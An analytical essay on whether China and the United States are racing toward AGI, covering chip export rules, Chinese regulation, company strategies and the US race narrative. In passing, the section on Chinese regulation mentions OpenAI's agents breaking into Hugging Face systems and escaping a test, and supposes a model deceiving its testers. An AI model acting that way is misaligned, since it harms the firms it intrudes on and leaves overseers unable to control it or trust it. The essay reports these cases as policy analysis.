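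In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) used Chinese government notices, local newspapers, speeches and institutes' websites to trace who was building what in the city. They found a cluster of state-backed computing centres and two research institutes with roots in Beijing, both of which say they are working toward general AI. One helped develop a large model called Zidong Taichu. The other, led by Peking University, is building a "social simulator", a virtual society in which software agents stand in for people.

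The simulator's developers hope AI will become more capable by interacting with something like real life, rather than learning only from text. They also offer the simulator to officials as a tool for monitoring population movements, testing policies and giving early warning of trouble. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it works, and describe China and the United States as racing to build AGI.

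The evidence for a national rollout is thin. Hannas and colleagues quote one institute's slogan about being based in Wuhan and serving the whole country, but many Chinese institutes could have written a similar one. They also say China's main science-funding agency confirmed state backing for the simulator, but the passage they quote is a general call for research on simulations with many agents and does not mention Wuhan. Most claims about the simulator come from the people building it, who need funding and have reason to promise a lot.

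Wuhan's computing capacity does not suggest a national crash programme either. Local sources projected that the whole city would have 30 exaflops in 2025. The industry ministry's figures imply that China had nearly 800 exaflops in June of that year. If both used the same measure, Wuhan's projected capacity was about 4 percent of the national total.

Even if CSET's findings are all correct, funding research toward a goal doesn't show that a government is racing to reach it. Governments have funded fusion power research for decades without treating it as an emergency. Better evidence of a race would be a government giving up other things to go faster. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows exactly what China spends on research. He guessed that 30 to 40 percent of its AGI funding might go to alternatives such as brain-inspired AI, based on the number of items in government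 funding documents. The guess is rough because the items could differ greatly in size.

If he is roughly right, the spending doesn't fit well with a belief that AGI is close. A government that expected its rival to reach AGI within a few years using large language models would probably put nearly all its resources into the same method. But a country short of chips has a good reason to look for a method that needs fewer of them, and Wuhan's Peking University group advertises "small data, big tasks". Given the studies, it is hard to argue that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI, but they offer little evidence of how urgent it considers AGI to be.

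### The chips China can buy and the chips it rents

Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies legally got round the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and this grew into a large business. By the end of 2026, rented computing power could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

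On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the rentals. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Foreign subsidiaries count if the ultimate parent is Chinese, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts renting them to such customers. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers use many times that number.

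Exporters also need a licence to ship any such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies operating there are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

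The H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, remained available to China under licence. By June 2026 Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to build their own chips. Bessent had been pressing for tighter controls, and weak Chinese demand makes the permitted sales look harmless.

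If he is right about the orders, Beijing is not racing by Chan's test, which is that a racer would import as many chips as it could. The obvious alternative explanation is that China wants to stop depending on American suppliers and will accept slower progress in the meantime. In the draft data-centre plan, officials set aside at least 80 percent of the technology for Chinese suppliers, chiefly Huawei. Every Nvidia chip bought instead is an order Huawei loses. Nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a security review in May 2026, which removed a barrier to their use in sectors with strict data rules.

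China has built technology on its own before when other countries withheld help. Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting*, drawing on Fortune, notes that China developed nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts, and built its own space station after American law excluded it from the international one. Chan says on the Brookings podcast that export controls give Chinese policymakers more reason to build their own chip supply chain.

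But low orders may have other causes. A Chinese company may need permission from two governments to buy an H200. Early in 2026 Beijing authorised DeepSeek to buy some, which suggests that companies could not order them without approval. Until November, companies could also rent better chips abroad, so they had less reason to buy a second-tier one. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. If he is right, the companies want the best hardware they can get, whatever the government's priorities.

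The next year should help to distinguish between these explanations. If H200 orders rise now that renting is harder, Chinese companies ordered few earlier mostly because better chips were available abroad. If orders stay low while Nvidia has chips to sell and Washington grants licences, discouragement by Chinese officials is the more likely cause.

On present evidence, Beijing seems willing to give up some speed for independence. That counts against the idea that it thinks AGI is near and decisive, since a government that expected the contest to end by 2028 would be unlikely to turn away foreign chips to help Huawei in 2030. Its choice is still consistent with a longer competition, because a country with its own chip industry could race later without Washington's permission. Such a country might also be harder to bring into an agreement.

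China's response to the November rule looks like calculation. Its commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China has strong countermeasures available. When Washington extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides then backed down. This time, Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen the day after the threat. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in an article carried by NDTV that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. China's restraint is easier to explain by what it would lose if the truce ended, although a government firmly convinced of American hostility could also have waited for a better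 moment to retaliate.

### Rules that cost Chinese companies time

China also slows its AI companies through regulation, mostly when they release products to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The measures also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Baidu waited months to open its chatbot to the general public because of these rules.

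Since September 2025, companies have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and add hidden markers to the files. Rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, took effect in July 2026. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft required these services to remind people to take a break after two hours and to hand the conversation to a human if someone threatened suicide.

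Since November 2025, China has also required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. The rule is not specific to AI, but it would probably apply if a Chinese company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. It would probably not apply if a model deceived its testers without causing damage.

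Most of these rules protect the Party's control over information or shield the public from fraud and emotional harm. They do not address the danger of people losing control of a very capable system. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train the most powerful model it can and test it internally without registering it. A Chinese company running the same test in which OpenAI's agents escaped would not have needed to register anything first.

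Chinese officials discuss the danger of losing control of AI. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers this danger and the spread of knowledge about weapons, but companies do not have to follow it. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, has said that AI must "remain under human control", and Xi told Trump something similar in Shenzhen.

The rules show that Beijing will make its companies wait when it sees a threat to its own authority, but they can't be counted as a slowdown for safety's sake. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says Chinese officials want widespread AI that they "can monitor and steer". A system that nobody could steer would threaten the Party as much as anyone, so the same concern for control might lead it to limit what companies train. It could extend registration from public services to large training runs. That would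 slow Chinese laboratories at the frontier, and it would be hard to explain as censorship.

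## What Chinese AI companies say and do

Chinese company founders talk about AGI far more freely than Chinese officials do. In September 2025 Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, devoted a speech to artificial superintelligence. He said that AGI now looked certain and that AI would then go on to surpass people and improve itself. The Jamestown Foundation quotes him as calling superintelligence "the ultimate goal". According to ChinaTalk (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before.

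Wu's speech at Alibaba Cloud's annual developer conference, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), was largely a case for cloud computing. He predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems and that perhaps five or six cloud platforms worldwide would be big enough to run them. He did not mention the United States, and Alibaba announced a partnership with Nvidia the same day. Earlier in 2025, in remarks quoted in ChinaTalk's staged debate, he gave a commercial reason for wanting AGI. He said that wages make up about half of world GDP, so AGI would create "the world's largest industry".

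Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, replied that most Chinese companies work on applications. He and Wu can both be right, since most companies everywhere work on applications and there can be a race even if only a few aim for AGI. Chinese executives also disagreed about AGI in early 2025. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Tang Jie of Zhipu wanted to lead the world in large models on the way to AGI. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI at the time was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

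The fullest statement from 2026 comes from DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, who spoke to investors for four hours in a meeting whose contents leaked in July. Momentum Works (2026) translated part of the question-and-answer session but warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. State-owned Yicai, which also worked from a transcript, reported that he puts long-term AGI ahead of maximising profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

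Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's next model should above all be useful to DeepSeek, because a model that speeds up the company's own research is the fastest route to AGI. He expects AI to accelerate AI research until progress becomes "non-linear", but he doesn't expect AGI to arrive suddenly at some critical point. He also expects the gaps between companies to stay small and to be differences in time and cost, so that nobody earns windfall profits. Liang believes in AGI, but he doesn't seem to believe that whoever reaches it first wins everything.

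DeepSeek's conduct mostly fits what Liang said. The company puts little effort into video generation, 3D generation or world models, all of which have commercial uses. Its researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which concludes that Liang "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". That account comes from Liang, who was trying to attract patient investors, and a company that is behind benefits from saying that the race is long. His own investment is better evidence. He put up about $3 billion, or 40 percent of DeepSeek's first outside funding round of 50 billion yuan. This also kept him in control of a company valued at roughly $52 billion, so it shows confidence in the business as well as in AGI.

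### Spending, chips and new models

Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. By the end of June 2026 it had spent 190 billion, according to a Chinese newspaper report from the company's 2026 cloud conference (叶, 2026, *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*). That is half the money in a little under half the time, so its spending is on track with the plan it announced.

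At the same conference Wu set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Goldman Sachs estimates that Alibaba has 5 to 6 gigawatts now and will add 1 to 2 a year. Even at the higher rate, Alibaba would have about 18 gigawatts by the end of 2032, so either the bank expects it to build faster later or the target is partly aspirational. Citi expects the company to spend 258 billion yuan, or about $38 billion, in 2027. The four largest American cloud companies announced spending that averages about $160 billion each for a single year.

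In early 2025 ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued that the real bottleneck in China was belief in AGI. China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, but they were spread across small clusters that were often underused. The Believer answered that Chinese companies would build big clusters if they had better chips. The evidence from 2026 favours the Believer, at least for the leading companies. An Alibaba data-centre manager said in August that almost none of the company's chips were idle, and staff at the conference said they built new clusters whenever they could get chips. Liang called computing power his biggest constraint and said the main gap with the United States was in resources, not know-how.

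However, busy chips do not show that a company is pursuing AGI. Many of Alibaba's chips are serving customers, and Wu told investors in August that the company could gain market share quickly only by building AI data centres. Liang also named high-quality labelled data as a constraint, one that chips would not relieve because the data takes time to produce. He said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it.

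Alibaba is also designing its own chips. Its subsidiary T-Head had shipped 560,000 AI chips by April 2026 and plans to start selling a new one, the Zhenwu V900, in early 2027. Alibaba says that up to 500,000 of these will work together in one cluster, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches new AI chip* (2026). That is the most the design allows, and nobody has announced a cluster that large. Building one would be expensive, and the factories that make the chips already struggle to meet demand.

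The models are growing too. By September 2026 Alibaba's best model, Qwen3.8-Max, had 2.4 trillion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in China, had 2.8 trillion, according to *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). On 22 September Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen 4 was in training and that the versions after it would reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

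In the same announcement, Alibaba described an experiment in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build better versions of itself. Over about a month of fully automated runs, Qwen3.8-Max designed training methods, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. Over 33 cycles, its score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, rose from 40 to 45. An outside firm compiles the index, but Alibaba chose which result to publish. If the runs were aimed at tasks like those in the index, the model may have improved less at other things. Still, the company is now using computing power on the process that Wu described in 2025 as the last stage before superintelligence.

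Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, opened the conference by talking about turning breakthroughs into "value creation". The company presented tools for simultaneous interpretation, audiobooks and product images. Zhang's description of Chinese AI therefore fits much of what Alibaba does, even though its chief executive talks about superintelligence.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This figure doesn't measure the gap between China and the United States, though people often use it that way because Chinese companies make many of the leading open models. American companies also release open models, and a Chinese company may keep its best one closed.

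In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. This is closer to a national comparison and directly concerns a dangerous ability. However, the gap could be larger or smaller in other areas, such as scientific research, depending on how heavily a company trained its models on code. Results for two models are also weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

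Neither estimate can cover either side's unreleased models. A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart the models are in ability, because models improved less in four months of 2023 than in four months of 2026. If a month of automated runs really can raise a model's benchmark score by an eighth, a measurement from the spring may be out of date by autumn.

A country can also have a model nearly as good as its rival's without having enough computing power to run it for many users. Edelman, the former Obama adviser, told Brookings that estimates of the American lead ranged from three to 18 months. He thinks the lead matters less than which country can spread AI through its economy.

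### Why they give their models away

Wu said in 2025 that Alibaba wanted Qwen to be "the Android of the AI era". Google gives Android away to phone makers and earns money from the services people use on it. Similarly, a business that builds its software on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's servers to run it. By September 2025 Alibaba had released more than 300 open models, and users had downloaded them over 600 million times.

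DeepSeek has less of a cloud business to support, and it earns nothing when other companies run its models on their own machines. Its main income comes from businesses that pay to use the models on DeepSeek's servers, which Liang suggested could bring in a few hundred million dollars in 2026. According to *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, he also said that openness costs DeepSeek some profit but gives its staff a sense of achievement and holds the company together. This is plausible for researchers who want other scientists to use their work and could find jobs elsewhere.

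Open models also help Chinese companies win customers abroad who might not trust a Chinese company with their data. Edelman says some American companies quietly run Chinese open models because they cost about 5 percent as much as the American alternatives. European officials have told him they worry about depending on American companies that could cut them off. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, although the model may still have hidden security flaws.

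At first, none of this looks like a race for sole advantage. A company that expected AGI to give its owner power over everyone else would be unlikely to let rivals download its best model.

But a company that is behind gives up much less by sharing its work than the leader would. OpenAI and Anthropic already have stronger models, so they gain little from a DeepSeek release, and DeepSeek keeps its data, its unpublished methods and whatever it is training next. Open releases are good evidence that Chinese companies are competing for users now, but weaker evidence of what those companies would do if one of them took the lead.

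Liang has said that DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open. If DeepSeek moved ahead of the American companies and still did this, it would be giving up an advantage, which would be evidence of a real commitment to openness. Alibaba has made no comparable promise about superintelligence, and it releases open models because they help it sell computing power. If it could earn more by selling access to a closed model, it would have a commercial reason to stop giving its best models away.

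### Safety promises and what outsiders can check

Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, adopted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish frameworks that set out which risks they would find intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments from a Chinese industry association, which include testing models for safety. Both sets of commitments are voluntary. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for severe risks in July 2025, but it does not bind the companies.

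Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to test for dangerous capabilities than closed American models are. Anyone with enough computing power can download a model and test whether it helps with hacking or making weapons, without the developer's permission. They can also repeat tests after others publish their results. But the model is already public by then, so if a test finds something dangerous, the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

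Outsiders can't see what a company tested before releasing a model, whether the results delayed the release, or how the company supervises its unreleased models. This matters more as companies use their models to build new ones. If Alibaba ran automated training for a month, people testing the finished model wouldn't know unless the company published its logs or let inspectors in.

The executives' own words are not reassuring. In his 2025 speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He said he was optimistic and described factories and households with countless agents working around the clock, but he did not discuss how people would stay in control. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors, though a founder raising money has little reason to mention them. Tang of Zhipu is a partial exception, since he has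 named "superalignment" (getting AI that is more capable than people to do what people want) as part of his company's research.

These executives seem to share the American belief that AGI is achievable, but not the fear of it that many American executives express. Persuading them would therefore take more evidence of danger. That evidence might reach them faster through customers, insurers or regulators than through arguments about catastrophe.

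### Whose race it is

The Jamestown Foundation sees companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance as parts of a "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. It cites Wu's 2025 speech as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". This follows only if Wu was speaking for the Party, but he had good commercial reasons to say what he did. The State Council's AI Plus opinions, published a month earlier, also do not name general AI as a goal.

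Chinese companies compete with each other. Liang complained that far too many of them were building the same kind of model and spreading resources thin, compared with perhaps three companies in the United States. He expects three or four to survive in China after a price war. DeepSeek turned down outside money for years, then accepted it in 2026 under growing pressure from rivals including ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu. A state running a crash programme would probably have merged some of these companies or told them to divide up the work.

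Alibaba has invested in two of its rivals, Moonshot and Zhipu, and Tencent has invested in Zhipu and DeepSeek. These stakes let a large company profit even if a start-up builds the better model. Microsoft also invested in OpenAI, so such investments are not a sign of state direction.

Chinese companies compete with American ones partly on price. According to ChinaTalk, Liang expects the United States to stay ahead in capability for now, while China makes intelligence cheap, as it did with many manufactured goods. Alibaba announced its first cloud regions in Brazil, France and the Netherlands in 2025. Companies can compete hard for such markets without believing that the winner will control the future.

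Chips are a better test of state direction because the state's wishes and the companies' interests can conflict over them. Liang told investors that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. He said DeepSeek bought them mainly to support Chinese hardware, and that his competitors needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Investors asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else, presumably because they doubted it would work well.

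If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek goes along with Beijing's policy but gets other hardware where it can. The remark makes Will DePue's claim that DeepSeek trained on banned Blackwell chips more plausible, though Liang did not say which chips he meant. It also suggests another reason for the weak orders for Nvidia's H200. The same policy is partly an opportunity for Alibaba, because every company that gives up Nvidia is a possible customer for T-Head. Since pressure to buy Chinese chips costs DeepSeek money and may earn Alibaba some, compliance alone is weak evidence of whether a company shares the government's aims.

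The authorities have also restricted foreign travel by some AI staff. Companies also have reason to worry about rivals hiring their researchers or learning their secrets, but few would choose to keep their researchers from attending conferences abroad, so the restrictions look like a state protecting a strategic asset. They do not control what the staff build, however. They are also hard to reconcile with the open release of the models these people make, unless officials think the researchers' knowledge is worth more than any one model.

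A state shareholder gives officials another way to make their wishes known to a company. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, is among DeepSeek's backers, according to Fortune (2026). Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". This is compatible with the fund's investment, because he was explaining why DeepSeek must earn its own money, and a fund that buys shares expects a return.

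They do not need shares to do so. ChinaTalk's Skeptic recalls that Premier Li Keqiang courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, and that the government later targeted Alibaba in its crackdown on technology firms. Chinese founders know this story, which helps explain why Liang speaks of a "historic mission" to overcome the shortage of advanced hardware while trying to keep DeepSeek out of politics.

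On this evidence, the companies chose AGI as a goal on their own, and they mostly compete for customers, staff and investment. The state can stop them or make their work slower and more expensive, and it has done both, so Beijing's view of the danger matters more for a slowdown than the founders' views do. The press has reported that Beijing may limit exports of advanced open-weight models. Such limits would conflict with Liang's stated plans for DeepSeek and with Alibaba's way of finding cloud customers, but neither company could openly refuse to comply.

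## Why the United States says it is racing

American officials openly say that they are in an AI race, while Chinese leaders avoid saying so. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and declared at the start of the plan that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. But officials have disagreed about what the country would gain by winning, and some may care less about beating China than about avoiding regulation.

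### Official texts since 2021

The race had official backing before ChatGPT existed. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair. Schmidt and his vice chair, Work, introduced the commission's final report in March 2021. They wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that Americans had not yet grappled with how deeply AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. The commission concluded that "we must win the AI competition" (The Washington Times, 2021), and in the report's chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners urged the government to organise itself to win.

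When NSCAI wrote of a race for AI supremacy, it did not mean a sprint to AGI. The executive summary of its *Final Report* says the race "is not like the space race to the moon". NSCAI also thought the United States could compete without ending joint research with China, Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

AGI became the goal of the race in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, defined as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The commissioners called the two countries "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. They were judging important technologies in general,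 so their assessment does not establish that China had an AGI project to beat.

The Trump administration continued the race but changed its goal. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The resulting Action Plan, as Transformer describes it, seeks dominance by getting other countries to adopt American technology. Its measures include removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and having the government, especially the military, buy more AI, but they do not include a state AGI project. Some of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close, so they would have little reason to want one.

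A White House accord deals more directly with danger. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. None of these measures limits how fast the companies develop AI.

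On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of SI, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He called SI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Taken literally, his refusal to let anyone "control or stifle" SI would also rule out a deal with China, but given his audience, he may have meant only global institutions.

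The official wording since 2025 fits a government competing for markets and prestige better than one that believes AGI is near and decisive. Federal spending does too. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, but that is about 1/400 of what large American companies plan to spend on AI in 2026. Classified budgets probably wouldn't narrow the gap much. The government mostly leaves companies to pay for the race, so their reasons for racing strongly affect its speed.

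### Who built the race narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argues that the story of a race to AGI comes mostly from American actors, many of whom benefit from it. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Elsewhere he calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become self-fulfilling. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he finds it plausible that AI could one day let a leader make its advantage permanent, but he disputes that China is already competing for such an advantage.

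An article in Transformer describes how companies brought the narrative into policy. It draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so the two accounts are not independent.

Transformer traces American fears to the 2017 plan by China's State Council. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. His prepared notes, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen those companies. Among defence contractors that made similar arguments, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and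 Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

This evidence shows that companies used the race argument and had reason to. Showing that the argument influenced officials would also require evidence that they would have acted differently without it. Altman's early attempt is a counterexample, because one of the officials concluded that he was using the claim as "a sales pitch".

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is a better example of possible industry influence. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, and it recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial suppliers. VentureBeat reported that Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. However, the commissioners were chosen by members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries,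 who may already have agreed with most of what technology executives would tell them about AI competition.

People connected with the commission also moved into government. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the October 2022 export controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the think tank CSET and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had been an NSCAI commissioner and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. These officials seem to have had real influence, but it was hardly commercial, since the controls cost Nvidia sales and much of the industry later opposed tightening them. Transformer attributes the controls partly to a belief that whoever reached AGI first would dominate. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, funded CSET and several related groups. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's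 main funder, as the article discloses.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines industry influence in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. It finds that industry witnesses linked unrestrained AI development to American values and that several senators then made the same link. But the witnesses may not have persuaded them, since senators choose whom to invite and may already have held that view.

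In 2025 companies also borrowed some of the White House's language, presumably because they had noticed which arguments it liked. When the White House asked for comments on its coming Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google welcomed the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a phrase from an order Trump had signed about seven weeks earlier.

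Appeals to the race with China do not always succeed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A lobbyist quoted by Lawfare said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the United States in the race, and advertisements made the same case, but the ban did not become law.

### The order Trump would not sign

The clearest example of how such decisions get made is an executive order planned for May 2026. Banks and other institutions had become alarmed that new models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, could find weaknesses in the world's software. The White House's draft asked developers to submit their most capable models for a voluntary security review 14 to 90 days before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, 2026). Trump postponed signing it hours before the ceremony on 21 May. He told reporters,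 "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to endanger that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press, 2026).

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the signing of Trump's AI executive order, with help from officials there who already favoured speed. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks sees the race with China as potentially existential and thinks any federal regulation would harm American companies. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) confirms that all three men spoke to Trump in the hours around the decision, but one of its sources said Trump delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation". Musk denied any influence and wrote on X that he and Trump had spoken only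 after Trump declined to sign.

These accounts are compatible if the callers told Trump what he already thought. The callers may have changed the timing of the decision and the details of the order without changing his mind. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI supported the order.

By 2 June Trump had signed a new version. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. The previous maximum was 90 days. There was a strategic case for the shorter review, because American models were perhaps four to seven months ahead of Chinese ones on some measures. A 90-day wait before each release could have used up much of that lead in the products people can buy, although companies could have kept developing new models in the meantime. But the review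 was voluntary and companies could have declined it, so the original order posed little threat to the lead.

The episode also counts against a purely ideological explanation. An administration that had promised deregulation accepted a form of review when it saw a specific danger to banks and infrastructure. The review required little sacrifice and did not slow development, so this is weak evidence of what the administration would do if safety required giving up the lead.

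### The case that racing is rational

The race narrative can benefit companies and still be correct. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the security case for racing in order to criticise it. Accepting that case requires believing that AGI is near and would bring a decisive advantage, that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or is likely to start.

A more modest argument for racing does not require AGI. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them is useful to any intelligence service. If China got one first, it could use it to look for ways into American banks, power grids and military networks. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race to AGI, accept that AI is a potent tool for undermining an adversary's cyber defences. This argument depends little on who governs China, and the models released in 2026 have made it stronger.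 It supports staying ahead, but also using the lead to repair American software before others catch up. The May order was partly meant to get those repairs made.

The larger military claims are more speculative. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage even against nuclear weapons. For example, it might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence cheap enough to stop a retaliatory strike. The political scientist James Fearon replies that such efforts could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test either view yet, but a cautious defence planner might still prepare for Aschenbrenner's scenario because the loss would be enormous if he were right.

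China's closeness is the most contested part of the case for racing. Supporters argue that the US lead is only a few months, so even a short pause could lose it. But in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for a lead that will soon be gone. He cites a performance gap that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

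They disagree mainly about whether a lead will grow once AI does most AI research. If it does, a lead of a few months could become unbeatable, as Aschenbrenner expects. If methods keep spreading through publications, open models and espionage, the leader will stay ahead for only a few months. Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those models now exist, and Chinese companies do not seem to have fallen hopelessly behind. However, the prediction was about later cycles, and companies in both countries have only recently begun to automate much of their research.

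The assumption that a rival will race poorly describes the Chinese state today. Supporters can answer that Beijing might start later, as Aschenbrenner does when he expects the Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI and then become a formidable competitor. He may be right, but evidence about what China is doing now can hardly refute a prediction about what it will do later. A government that relied on this prediction would have a reason to race even against a country that was not racing.

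Another argument for speed is that slowing development could also slow progress on safety. Researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to control them, and such systems could help with the research. This would give a safety-minded government a reason to keep moving, but only if researchers get enough time with each generation of models before the next one arrives.

None of these premises requires the United States to be a democracy. An authoritarian America would have just as much reason to fear a decisive Chinese advantage, and so would a democratic America facing a democratic China that it did not trust. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) distinguishes this self-interested case from the moral claim that the world would be better if a particular country won.

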